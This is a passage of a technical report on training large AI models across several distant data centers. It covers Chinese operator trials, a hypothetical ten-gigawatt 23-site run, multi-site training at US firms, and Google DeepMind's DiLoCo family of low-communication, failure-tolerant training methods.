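| Liu Yunjie, December 2025 | 2,000 km | not given | not given for the 98% | 98% | director's statement in state media |
| Purple Mountain Laboratories, August 2025 | 2,000 km | 24 | 101 billion parameters | 89% to 98% | white paper with training logs |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and two operators, 2025 | 1,500 km | mixed types, no number | not given | not given | mention in the Purple Mountain white paper |
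| China Mobile, March 2026 | over 100 km | not given | not given | 98% | operator's statement in the trade press |
| China Unicom, September 2026 | not given | mixed types, no number | not given | not given | executive's speech in state media |

周 and colleagues complain that the industry makes many announcements and discloses very few details. The two 98% figures in this table therefore do not confirm each other. China Mobile's could come from a run that split the model differently and used a different batch size and number of chips, all of which affect the percentage more than distance does. China Mobile also took part in DiLoCoX, a 107-billion-parameter run over slow links that is described in a technical paper.

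The evidence on the links is stronger. In November 2026 China Mobile and its partners sent 1.6 terabits per second on one wavelength of light over 960 km, according to IT之家's *中国移动完成业界首个基于 230GBaud 的单波 1.6Tb/s 长距传输试验*. That is twice the rate per wavelength in China Telecom's trials. The engineers used the most common type of backbone fiber, so operators might be able to upgrade existing routes by replacing only the equipment at the ends. Four such wavelengths would halve the 0.89 seconds China Telecom's 500 km link took to carry the gradient of a 177-billion-parameter model. But China Mobile's test covered only transmission, and no one trained a model over the link.

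Delay is not much of an obstacle on the national network either. 环球网 reported in May 2026 that data takes at most about 20 milliseconds to travel between any two of China's eight national computing hubs. With one exchange per step, this delay is about a thousandth of a 16-second step.

### Whether any leading model came from several sites

Claims that China had already done this are older than all of these trials. In 2024 Patrick Moorhead, chief analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, wrote on X that China was the first country to train a single generative AI model across several data centers with different kinds of chips. According to Morales in *China makes AI breakthrough, reportedly trains generative AI model*, Moorhead heard this in conversation around a confidential meeting that was presumably about something else. There was no information on the model.

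Google's Gemini 1.5 makes the word "first" doubtful, but Moorhead could still have been right about the mixture of chips. The Chinese trials make his story more plausible, since 周 and colleagues combined 24 H20s with four Chinese two-chip cards in one run and reported 95% efficiency, counting each of those cards as one chip. The trials don't confirm his story, because they all came later and none of the accounts identifies the model he had heard about.

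None of the Chinese announcements names a leading model that a developer trained across distant sites. This is weak evidence that no such model exists, because companies seldom publish where they train. Chinese companies' public statements suggest that they concentrate training instead. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on a cluster of 2,048 chips, which fits easily into one building, and China Telecom also used a single cluster for its best model. Zhipu, another leading developer, said in July 2026 that it had established a data center in the one-gigawatt class with only Chinese chips. A site already running at that power would rival the largest in the world, so the figure may describe planned capacity. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at one site in Inner Mongolia. 聯合新聞網's *京東雲以摩爾線程GPU為底座 建設十萬卡智算集群* reports both Zhipu's statement and DeepSeek's plan.

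Government policy also encourages large clusters. In September 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called for the "orderly deployment" of clusters with 10,000, 100,000 or more accelerator cards, according to Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster*. The State Council's work report for 2026 also proposed ultra-large clusters, according to *国外超大规模智算集群体系结构发展的10个趋势*. A cluster of 100,000 cards could in principle span several buildings or even several sites, but building one would be an odd way to start if the aim were to spread the chips out.

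Zhou and colleagues expect the few companies that train the largest general models to split a training run only when they must. They think such a company would look for at most three data centers in the same city with the same kind of chip, and would rather move servers closer together than train over a long distance. An attacker would then have two or three targets in one city instead of a single target.

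### The state's plan for 2 trillion yuan of data centers

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that China was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on AI data centers over five years. According to TelecomTV's *China turns to telcos to manage $295bn AI infrastructure plan*, China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the sites, Huawei would supply most of the AI chips, and the state would pay mainly by issuing debt. *China's reported AIDC plan could put telcos at center of AI ecosystem* (Tomás, 2026) reports that Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology. The plan would also bring forward the target for a nationwide computing network from 2030 to 2028.

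The sources told Bloomberg that the plan was at an early stage, and the reported terms do not include the number or size of the sites. The spending would average $59 billion a year. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026.

The choice of operators could matter more for multi-site training than the sum. China Mobile and China Telecom own long-distance fiber, and both have tested training between data centers. If they also ran most of the new sites, one company could control both a link and the chips at each end, without having to rent capacity from a rival or agree on a schedule with it. 周 and colleagues name separate ownership as one of the main obstacles to training across Chinese data centers, and had seen no earlier Chinese trial that dealt with it.

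### Why Chinese organizations want to link their sites

When it presented its system, China Mobile, like China Telecom, cited the limits on power and cooling at a single data center as one reason to train across sites. But the Chinese documents focus far more on making use of existing chips.

周 and colleagues describe China's stock of advanced chips as "few, mixed and scattered". The chips are few because of American export controls, and mixed because Chinese manufacturers pursue several incompatible designs while still trying to keep up with Nvidia. They are scattered because local governments treated AI computing as public infrastructure and built their own centers in many cities. The dispersal is thus partly an unplanned result of local investment, and the national network is an attempt to make up for it.

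*织就算力一张网* (2026), a Chinese newspaper feature, calls the result "computing islands". In it, an executive at the national supercomputing network's main node in Zhengzhou says better scheduling between centers raised use of the network's capacity from under 50% to full load. Nationwide, 71.4% of computing capacity was in use in mid-2026, according to Xinhua's *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026). The same article describes a center in the mountains of Hubei with about 150 petaflops. If that figure counts 16-bit operations, as is usual for AI, the center equals about 150 H100 chips, and it would take more than 800 like it to match Alibaba's site at Zhangbei. Linking such centers is useful for small jobs, but it would add little computing power to a frontier training run and would introduce more links that can fail.

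Official documents give the same reasons. *算力互联互通行动计划*, a government action plan, aims to connect the country's public computing capacity across owners, chip designs and regions by 2028 to use it more efficiently. *智能算力服务研究报告* (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, 2026) lists scattered and incompatible chips, network bottlenecks and poor matching of supply with demand as the problems to solve. *数算融合网络技术发展研究* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recommends cooperation between computing centers to overcome shortages at any one of them. Liu argues in *Qiushi* that China should be "winning through strength in numbers" because it cannot copy the West's reliance on the best chips.

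None of these Chinese sources gives surviving an attack as a motive. Liu comes closest. He calls computing power a matter of national security and mentions defense, but in Ginger River Review's translation he is concerned that AI companies, factories and the military would suffer if computing power did not reach them efficiently. All About Industries also mentions defense as a use for computing power that is available nationwide. Of the sources here, only the Russian site MForum.ru connects linked data centers with attack. Its report on China Mobile's system says decentralized AI would be harder to destroy, but does not attribute that idea to the company.

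Public documents may not reveal whether protection against attack is a motive, and a network built to pool spare chips could serve a government that later wanted such protection. Chinese businesses talk about reducing financial risk. Fang Lei, who discussed the national network with China Securities Journal in June 2026, said that a fast private network lets companies build in several places, so their investment doesn't depend on the success of any one region. A developer of large models can also buy capacity from two providers in different places and use it together.

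## A ten-gigawatt run across 23 sites: what frontier scale demands

No Chinese trial with a published distance used more than 1,024 chips, far fewer than the most capable models need. In 2025, Epoch AI calculated what a much larger run would require, to see whether companies could get around the shortage of power in any one place. It chose 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and designed a 4,800 km fiber network to connect them, which nobody has built. Together the plants could supply 10 gigawatts.

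Ten gigawatts would be enough for about 3.7 million Nvidia GB200-generation chips. They would match the computing power of roughly 9 million H100s, or 12 times that of the largest single site in late May 2026.

### From batch size to bandwidth

The model in the study has 72 trillion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only some of them, in this case 4 trillion. Epoch AI assumes 100 days of training on 2,000 trillion tokens. For comparison, Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model whose training details Epoch AI knew, has 2 trillion parameters and trained on more than 30 trillion tokens.

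Batch size determines how often the sites have to synchronize. More text per step makes the gradient more accurate, but beyond a point called the critical batch size, extra text barely helps. Bergsma and colleagues (2025) argue that the critical batch size grows with the square root of the amount of training data. From their results, Epoch AI extrapolates a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens for this run, so training on 2,000 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 million steps. To finish in 100 days, each step can last about 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI rounds this to 5 seconds and allows synchronization to add at most 5%, or 250 milliseconds.

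The sites form a ring, and each one exchanges data only with its two neighbors. Epoch AI's design splits the gradient into 23 pieces. Partial sums of each piece travel around the ring in both directions, with each site adding its own values, until the two sums meet on the far side. The completed sum then travels back. The trip out and back covers 4,800 km of fiber, half the ring each way, which takes the signal 24 milliseconds. The switches at the 23 sites add less than 1 millisecond.

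Each link carries about one full gradient in each direction, or 1,152 terabits at 16 bits per entry. To send that in the remaining 226 milliseconds, a link needs about 5 petabits per second (Pbps). Epoch AI chose 6 Pbps, which brings the whole exchange to about 220 milliseconds. If the chips wait for the whole exchange, relative efficiency is about 96%.

The batch size is the weakest step in this chain. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), written by engineers at Meta, puts the critical batch size of recent models at tens of millions of tokens. DeepSeek V3 used at most 63 million. If Epoch AI's run could use no more than that, it would need 17 times as many steps, each lasting 0.27 seconds, and relative efficiency would fall to about 56%. The run's much larger dataset probably justifies a larger batch, though. DeepSeek V3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and applying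 the square-root rule to its batch gives about 730 million tokens for a dataset of 2,000 trillion. Relative efficiency would then be about 94%. The design depends on that rule holding for a dataset more than a hundred times larger than DeepSeek's.

### What the network would cost

A 6 Pbps link has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. According to Bansal (2025), a Microsoft executive, the company's entire long-distance network had a capacity of a little over 2 Pbps. But Epoch AI finds that links of this size would be cheap compared with the data centers:

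| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Digging and laying the cable | 4,800 km at $53,000 per km | $256 million |
| Fiber and casing | 4,800 km at $6,700 per km | $32 million |
| Switches | about 240 at each of 23 sites | $120 million |
| Total | | about $410 million |

Building the data centers would cost about $90 billion and the chips another $150 billion, so the network adds less than 1% to construction costs.

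The list leaves out the transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. At 800 Gbps per wavelength, a 6 Pbps link needs 7,500 transceivers at each end, so 23 links need 345,000. At an illustrative price of $10,000 each, they would cost $3.5 billion, more than eight times the total in the table. Epoch AI also allows at most $4.8 million for amplifiers, which the signal needs every 60 to 100 km. With 120 pairs of fibers along the whole route, that is about $500 to $830 per pair at each stop, which looks much too low. A more realistic total for the network might be $4 billion or more. That is about 4% of construction costs, so Epoch AI's conclusion that a developer could afford the network still holds, but its estimate of under 1% is probably too low.

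Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. A developer would also need permits from many jurisdictions, years of construction, and several hundred thousand long-distance transceivers.

### How far China Telecom's link falls short

China Telecom's 500 km trial used a 3.2 Tbps link. The gradient of a model with 1 trillion parameters is 16 terabits, so it would take 5 seconds to cross that link in one direction, about 2,000 times the signal delay. Applying the synchronization formula to several links, with a computing time of 4.8 seconds per step and no overlap, gives these results:

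| Model | Link | Signal delay | Sending time | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters | 3.2 Tbps, 500 km | 0.0025 s | 5 s | 49% |
| 1 trillion parameters | 64 Tbps, 500 km | 0.0025 s | 0.25 s | 95% |
| 72 trillion parameters | 3.2 Tbps, 500 km | 0.0025 s | 6 minutes | 1% |
| 72 trillion parameters | 1 Pbps, 4,800 km | 0.024 s | 1.15 s | 80% |
| 72 trillion parameters | 6 Pbps, 4,800 km | 0.024 s | 0.19 s | 96% |

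Bandwidth is the constraint in every row. A Chinese operator splitting a trillion-parameter run between two sites would need about 20 times the capacity of the trial link, or 80 wavelengths instead of four. This is within reach because ZTE tested a system with 80 wavelengths of 800 Gbps on China Telecom's live network in 2025. For Epoch AI's model, the operator would need almost 1,900 times the capacity on every link in the ring. China Telecom sees similar needs. MEA Tech Watch's *China Telecom Deploys 800G/λ and C+L Technologies to Power Distributed Training* reports that links between data centers with 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs need between 100 Tbps and several petabits per second.

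Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, expect delay to become the limit in the long run. They reason that most of the cost of a cable is in permits and digging, so a company can add fiber cheaply once it has opened a trench, but it can't make light travel faster through glass. They consider 1 Pbps between regions, the fourth row of the table, a reasonable assumption for the near future. Their reasoning about cost is sound, and Epoch AI's figures support it. But once an operator has bought enough bandwidth, the remaining delay is only 24 milliseconds, or 0.5% of a 4.8-second step.

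As in Corning's simulation, delay matters more when the exchange needs many rounds. Li and colleagues simulated training in which each gradient sum went around a ring of 1,024 individual chips, which passed on small pieces one after another. Training slowed sharply when the link between buildings had a delay of 1 millisecond, equivalent to about 200 km of fiber. Epoch AI's ring has only 23 members because each site first adds up the gradients of its own chips.

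Hollow-core fiber, which carries light through gas instead of glass, would cut the delay by about a third. Tom's Hardware reports that a field trial of the fiber involving China Telecom carried 51.3 Tbps over 206.5 km. For splitting a training run, that bandwidth is more useful than the shorter delay.

An operator could also send less data instead of building bigger links. One option is a low-communication method such as Google DeepMind's, which *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents as a way to train across distant data centers with lower bandwidth. Another is pipeline parallelism between sites, which mixture-of-experts models make more attractive because the gradient covers all 72 trillion parameters of Epoch AI's model, although each token uses only 4 trillion. A conventional model with 4 trillion parameters would take about as much computing but need only an eighteenth of the bandwidth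 to send its gradient.

Li and colleagues measured this effect on links with a sixteenth of the normal bandwidth. For a conventional model with 17 billion parameters, data parallelism between clusters was 28% faster than pipeline parallelism. For a 40-billion-parameter model with 128 experts per layer, pipeline parallelism was 49% faster. These tests used at most 128 chips, but the cause is the same at any size. Adding experts enlarges the gradient and leaves the pipeline's traffic unchanged. The fastest way to split a mixture-of-experts model may therefore be pipeline parallelism, which copes worse with the loss of a site.

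### What American companies do now

American developers already train across buildings, but the large runs they have described in any detail seem to use buildings that are close together.

Google has the longest public record of training across sites. *Gemini* (2023), its technical report on the first models of that name, describes training the largest of them across several data centers, with the copies of the model synchronized at every step. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, told the trade publication DCD that the run used several sites but would not say how many. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same approach with groups of 8,960 chips and reports that hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. Epoch AI estimates that this run used two to four buildings near each other. Patel and colleagues described a group of Google sites in Iowa and Nebraska, three of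 them about 15 miles apart and a fourth about 50 miles away, and expected Google to use them together.

Meta has published the most detail. Li and colleagues report that since Llama 4 the company has run training jobs on 100,000 or more GPUs across several buildings, with data parallelism between them. Only 11.3% of the traffic crosses between buildings. The chips can send each layer's gradient as soon as it is ready, so they keep computing during most of the exchange. In 99% of cases, data takes no more than 85 microseconds to travel between buildings. Light covers 17 km of fiber in that time, so the buildings cannot be much farther apart. Meta has tested longer distances only in simulations and with spools of fiber up to 500 km long. It plans to train across regions that may be more than 200 km apart, because power and grid limits keep it from putting enough chips in one place.

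OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters, according to *Multicluster training*, a set of online notes about the technique. The notes also cite an OpenAI paper on power supply, which describes the chips for one job filling most of a data center, or several data centers on the same electricity grid. Those data centers may be close together or far apart, since a single grid serves most of the eastern United States.

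In November 2025 Microsoft announced the longest published link between training sites, which connects a new campus in Atlanta to one in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) away according to GeekWire. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network of sites that work on one job over dedicated fiber, and it attributes the distance to the availability of land and power. The company's *Infinite scale* (2025) adds that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any single facility. A signal needs less than 6 milliseconds to cover the distance, so the design is plausible.

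But Microsoft has named no model that it trained this way and published no efficiency figure. Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, said at the time that nobody had yet run into the problem of training across regions, because nobody had reached the necessary scale. Microsoft announced only in June 2026 that it had finished the first data center on its Wisconsin campus (ServerNews, *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине*, 2026). Any frontier run that used this data center and the Atlanta one at full size would therefore be very recent.

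Suppliers now sell equipment for such runs. NVIDIA's *What Teams Use to Train Across Multiple Data Centers as One Fabric* claims that Spectrum-XGS, a network product, makes communication between chips in different data centers 1.9 times as fast. Google Cloud advertises a network that can connect 134,000 of Google's own chips in one data center and more than a million across several sites. These are claims about what a customer could do, but they do show that the companies expect demand.

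None of these developers gives protection from attack as a reason. Their main motive is access to electricity. At an industry forum, the Microsoft engineer Yawei Yin said that AI clusters were heading for 1 to 5 gigawatts, compared with 50 to 300 megawatts for an ordinary cloud data center. Yin added that the United States does not have that much spare power where companies want to build (Converge Digest).

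### Why a single campus is still the first choice

Epoch AI concludes that a split run is feasible, but that companies will avoid one as long as they can find enough power in one place. A split run has more points of failure and needs more complicated software for checkpoints, scheduling and synchronization. The developer has to deal with different permit rules, labor markets and suppliers at each site, and needs permission to lay fiber across state lines. A single campus is also less exposed to changes in training methods, because any method that works across distant sites also works within one, but a future method that needs constant communication might work only in one place.

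Yin's practical example of the extra points of failure was long-distance fiber, which excavators, rodents and landslides regularly damage. A synchronized run tolerates interruptions much less well than ordinary computing does. A ring can survive one break, because data can go around the other way. Two breaks at the same time can divide it into groups of sites that cannot reach each other, unless the operator has built spare routes, which Epoch AI's cost estimate does not include.

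Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* also describes training across several clusters as a less efficient fallback for companies without a large enough data center. Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt, then link sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each for runs above 10 gigawatts. Microsoft's campuses fit this pattern. When Microsoft announced the link, its Atlanta campus was the largest AI data center in the world by Epoch AI's count, with about 370,000 H100-equivalents. Linking two such campuses gives an attacker a second target, but neither is small or hard to find.

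The same is true of the 23 sites in the study. They would average about 435 megawatts, and Epoch AI starts to have difficulty finding data centers only below about 100 megawatts. Keeping every site under that size would take more than 100 sites, each of which would still need 6 Pbps links to both neighbors. A 100-megawatt site would have about 510 racks of chips with a combined network capacity of about 15 Pbps, and the two links would use 12 Pbps of that. Epoch AI sees little benefit in using 1,000 or more small sites, except perhaps to conceal them, and says such a run would need different methods.

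The difficulty of powering one huge site is partly specific to the United States, where a request to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid takes over 55 months to process. Utilities hesitate to build for one huge customer that might go bankrupt, and the highest-capacity transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. Epoch AI notes that China has high-voltage direct-current lines, and that some lines of this type carry more than 10 gigawatts. A Chinese company could therefore find it easier to power one enormous campus, and would have less reason to split a run unless it wanted to pool scattered chips or protect them.

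### Training work that needs less traffic

Epoch AI assumes that all 10 gigawatts go to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It calls this a worst case, because developers would use much of that computing power for reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data, which are easier to divide between sites.

In reinforcement learning, copies of the model write many answers to a set of tasks, a program scores the answers, and a training step adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The copies do not have to communicate while they write. If one site does the training and the others write answers, the links carry finished answers to the training site and updated parameters back.

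The answers take little data to send. If a site sends 64 bits for each token (its identity and the probability the model gave it), a billion tokens make 64 gigabits, which China Telecom's 3.2 Tbps link would carry in 0.02 seconds. The updated parameters of a trillion-parameter model take 5 seconds, the same as the gradient, but the other sites can keep writing answers with the old version while the new one arrives. If the model changes every ten minutes, the link carries an average of about 27 Gbps, less than 1% of its capacity. Pretraining the same model at 95% efficiency needs more than 2,000 times as much, 64 Tbps in the table above. The main drawback is that some answers come from a slightly outdated model, which can harm training if the version is too old.

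Generating synthetic data needs even less communication between sites. A model writes text for later training, no site has to wait for another, and the operator can send the finished text whenever the link is free.

The arithmetic for this is stronger than the practical evidence. Epoch AI points to INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect trained in 2025 with reinforcement learning, using answers generated on contributors' computers in many places. INTELLECT-2 demonstrates the method, but it is much smaller than frontier models. Microsoft says that training is no longer a single job, and lists reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation among the workloads that its linked campuses can share. Google Cloud's 2026 range includes products specifically for reinforcement-learning tasks such as calculating rewards. Neither company gives figures for the traffic between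 sites.

The training step is no easier to split, because it still produces a full gradient. An operator would probably keep it at one site or a few nearby ones. Every site that writes answers needs a recent copy of the model's parameters, so the model would survive if the training site failed. The operator would lose the training algorithm's running records, though, unless it had stored a checkpoint elsewhere.

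## Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo: training that continues when part of the system fails

Ordinary data parallelism between distant sites needs very high-bandwidth links and stops when one site drops out. Google DeepMind has published methods that address these problems. DiLoCo (2023) lets sites communicate far less often, Streaming DiLoCo (2025) spreads the data they still send over time, and Decoupled DiLoCo (April 2026) keeps most of the system training when part of it fails.

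### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, is designed for groups of chips with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023, *DiLoCo*). Each group, which could be a whole site, holds a full copy of the model. All copies start a round with the same parameters, and each trains on its own text for H steps without contacting the others. Each group then calculates how much its parameters have changed since the start of the round. The groups average these changes, apply the average to the starting parameters, and begin the next round from the result.

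For M copies, the update is:

average change = [(copy 1 − start) + (copy 2 − start) + … + (copy M − start)] ÷ M

running total = μ × previous running total + average change

new model = start + η × (average change + μ × running total)

The last two lines are the outer optimizer. The inner optimizer is the ordinary one that each copy uses at every step. The running total includes changes from earlier rounds, so the model keeps moving in directions on which several rounds agree. μ sets how slowly those earlier changes fade, and η sets the size of the update. Suppose a parameter starts a round at 0.50 and two copies end it at 0.56 and 0.60, so the average change is 0.08. Simple averaging would give 0.58. With μ = 0.9, η = 0.4 and a previous running total of 0.10, the new running total is 0.17 and the parameter moves to about 0.593. Douillard and colleagues tried simple averaging and found that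 it performed poorly.

The DiLoCo tests used small models, with at most 400 million parameters. In the main test, eight copies of a 150-million-parameter model trained for 64,000 steps and synchronized every 500 steps, or 128 times. The resulting model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for data parallelism with the same amount of computing. The comparison favored DiLoCo because the data-parallel run used its computing on very large batches, which help a small model little. A run that used the same computing for eight times as many steps reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. Synchronizing every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

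### Sending the model in fragments

DiLoCo sends less data in total, but each exchange is still as large as a full gradient, and the chips stand idle until it finishes. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, removed most of this wait by synchronizing one fragment of the model at a time while the chips continued training. They also sent each number in only 4 bits.

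*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) used 24 fragments and H = 24, so the system sends one fragment at every step and synchronizes each fragment once every 24 steps. For a model with 1 trillion parameters and a 16-terabit gradient, one fragment is about 0.67 terabits, or 0.17 terabits at 4 bits per entry.

A 3.2 Tbps link, like the one in China Telecom's 500 km trial, would carry the 16-bit fragment in 0.21 seconds, compared with 5 seconds for the full gradient. With 4.8 seconds of computing per step, relative efficiency rises from 49% to about 96%, even if the chips wait for every fragment. If they don't wait, the link only has to deliver each fragment within one step, which requires about 140 Gbps, compared with 64 Tbps for ordinary data parallelism at 95% efficiency. The same calculation for Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model gives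 about 10 Tbps per link instead of 6 Pbps.

Google DeepMind has tested these methods only on much smaller models, and there is a limit to how much operators can compress the data. In one test, sending 4 bits per entry instead of 16 raised the model's error by 0.09%, while sending 2 bits raised it by 32%.

Streaming DiLoCo still requires every copy to take part in every exchange. The 2023 paper claimed that DiLoCo was robust to the loss of a group of chips, but the Decoupled DiLoCo team wrote in 2026 that the earlier versions were as vulnerable as conventional training to local failures and slow machines. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) also calls DiLoCo's synchronization brittle, because one failed link can abort the whole exchange.

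### Learners that do not wait for each other

Decoupled DiLoCo divides the chips into learners, each of which trains its own copy of the model. A central synchronizer keeps the shared version and runs on ordinary processors because averaging takes little computing.

After every step, each learner reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment. When a fragment is due, the synchronizer waits for reports from a minimum number of learners, called the quorum, which is usually one. It then waits through a short grace window so that other learners can join. It collects the fragment from every learner that reported in time, averages the changes with a weight of zero for missing learners, applies the outer optimizer and sends the new fragment to all the learners. Each learner keeps training while it waits and swaps in the new fragment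 when it arrives.

The other learners' weights depend on how much text they have processed:

weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

Suppose a healthy learner processes 24 million tokens in 24 steps. Counting in millions, its weight is 24 × 1 = 24. A learner that has lost half its chips processes 12 million tokens in the same 24 steps, so its weight is 12 × 0.5 = 6. Its update counts a quarter as much as the healthy learner's, both because it saw less text and because smaller batches give noisier updates.

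The grace window must fit into time that the system would not otherwise use:

spare time = 2 × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronize)

The formula includes a factor of 2 because the team allows each exchange to overlap with two training steps. Two 4.8-second steps last 9.6 seconds, so after one second to reach the quorum and 0.2 seconds to synchronize, 8.4 seconds remain. In most tests the team limited the window to one step.

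This short wait makes a large difference to quality. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter model with eight learners on two types of Google chip that ran at different speeds, and compared three rules for the synchronizer:

| Rule | Goodput | Average text score | Average vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Wait for one learner | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
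| Wait for one, then allow a grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Goodput is the share of allotted computing time that chips spend on useful training steps. Without the grace window, the synchronizer often had only one learner's update to apply, and the model became much worse even though no chip was idle.

A learner that drops out briefly can resume with its slightly outdated copy and catch up as new fragments arrive. After a long absence, it copies the model and the inner optimizer's records from a healthy learner, which together are about three times the size of the model. It stores the updates that arrive during the transfer and applies them afterwards. The team allows a recovery to take at most H steps. For a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits per entry, the copy is 48 terabits, or 2 terabits per step over 24 steps. With 4.8-second steps, that takes about 420 Gbps on top of the regular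 traffic. The other learners continue training during the transfer.

### Training through constant failures

To test the method, the team assumed that each chip fails about once a year, which means a failure every 26 seconds across 1.2 million chips. The team compared the method with elastic training, in which a conventional system drops the failed group of chips and continues with the rest. The whole system has to pause while it reorganizes, and again when the group returns.

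| Simulated chips | Time between failures | Conventional, not elastic | Conventional, elastic | 8 learners | 16 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 3.5 minutes | 72% | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| 600,000 | 53 seconds | 38% | 69% | 94% | 96% |
| 1.2 million | 26 seconds | 27% | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 13 seconds | 18% | 40% | 80% | 86% |

The percentages are goodput, the share of running time spent on useful computing. At 1.2 million chips, a run that needs 100 days of useful computing would take about 114 days with eight learners and 172 days with elastic training. Douillard's announcement compares the 88% for eight learners with the 27% for non-elastic training. Google already uses elastic training, so its 58% is the fairer comparison.

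Goodput improves because a failure stops only the learner where it occurs. Each of the eight learners has 150,000 chips and has a failure about every 3.5 minutes. The system therefore has about the same goodput as a single elastic system with 150,000 chips, which is also 88% in the table.

The goodput figures come from a simulator that generated a schedule of failures. The team then trained real models on about a thousand chips, following that schedule by shrinking the batch whenever a simulated group of chips was missing. This tested how the missing work affected the model, but not whether the software can manage a million chips.

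The main test trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens. With eight learners and the failure rate for 1.2 million chips, the model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 69.8 on seven text benchmarks, compared with 69.7 for elastic training under the same conditions. On seven vision benchmarks, it averaged 58.6, compared with 59.4 for elastic training. A smaller test with a mixture-of-experts model also found little difference.

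### Larger models and distant regions

The team also compared models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters without simulated failures. With 9 billion parameters, Decoupled DiLoCo scored 68.0 on text and 55.3 on vision, while data parallelism scored 67.8 and 56.2. Decoupled DiLoCo's vision average was lower at all three sizes, by 0.8 to 2.1 points, so calling the two methods "equal" is slightly generous. However, when the team trained the 2-billion-parameter model on 1.3 trillion tokens, 50 times as many as before, Decoupled DiLoCo led by 1.5 points on vision and 0.4 on text.

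Results were more uneven after post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into a useful assistant. The 5-billion-parameter model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo scored 18.6 on a knowledge test, compared with 21.4 for data parallelism, and 35.4 on a mathematics test, compared with 23.8. Such large differences in both directions make it hard to draw conclusions from any single score.

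In the largest test, eight learners in four regions of the United States trained a 12-billion-parameter model over ordinary connections of 2 to 5 Gbps. They took about as long per step as eight learners in one data center, while data parallelism over the same connections was more than 10 to 20 times slower. This speed is plausible because, if the run also used 24 fragments, each was about 8 gigabits at 16 bits per entry, which such a connection carries in 1.6 to 4 seconds.

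The comparison with data parallelism is less useful, as the team acknowledges, because it did not try to provide more than the minimum bandwidth. China Telecom's 3.2 Tbps link would carry the 12-billion-parameter model's whole gradient in 0.06 seconds, so an operator with dedicated fiber would gain little speed from low-communication training at this size. The team published no benchmark scores for the model and did not report a region dropping out during the run.

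### The cost of more copies

An operator who wants protection from attack would prefer many sites, but DiLoCo works best with few copies of the model. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, summarize the findings of *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) and related work. DiLoCo's results change predictably with model size, and with few copies it can match or beat data parallelism using the same amount of computing. But quality falls as the number of copies or the number of steps between exchanges increases.

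The reason is that copies that train separately move in different directions. The Decoupled DiLoCo team found that the copies' changes were almost at right angles to each other. When M changes at right angles have the same length, their average is only 1/√M as long, about 35% for eight copies and 25% for 16. The team therefore averages the lengths and directions separately, so the combined change keeps its full length. With 16 copies, this raised the average text score of a 2-billion-parameter model from 52.7 to 54.5 and the vision score from 28.2 to 33.6. Even so, 16 copies did slightly worse than eight in the failure tests. The team expects larger models and more training text to reduce this drop in quality.

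Papers published since then confirm the problem and offer partial remedies:

- In July 2026, Horoi and colleagues proposed IsoLoCo, which rebalances the averaged change so that a few strong directions do not dominate it. They tried up to 128 copies, and IsoLoCo consistently beat DiLoCo and came closer to data parallelism. Their largest model had 1 billion parameters.
- In November 2026, Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *LACCO*, addressed a different cost. When chips train during an exchange, the update they receive is already slightly out of date. LACCO avoids this by alternating between two sets of parameters. It did better than other methods that overlap training with communication, on models of up to 0.5 billion parameters and with up to 16 copies, but its designers left hardware failures to future work.

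An earlier paper, *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025), reports a less favorable result. Its version of DiLoCo produced a worse model than data parallelism, and post-training did not close the gap. The Decoupled DiLoCo team attributes the difference to how well the method works during pretraining. If that is right, an operator cannot expect good results without careful tuning.

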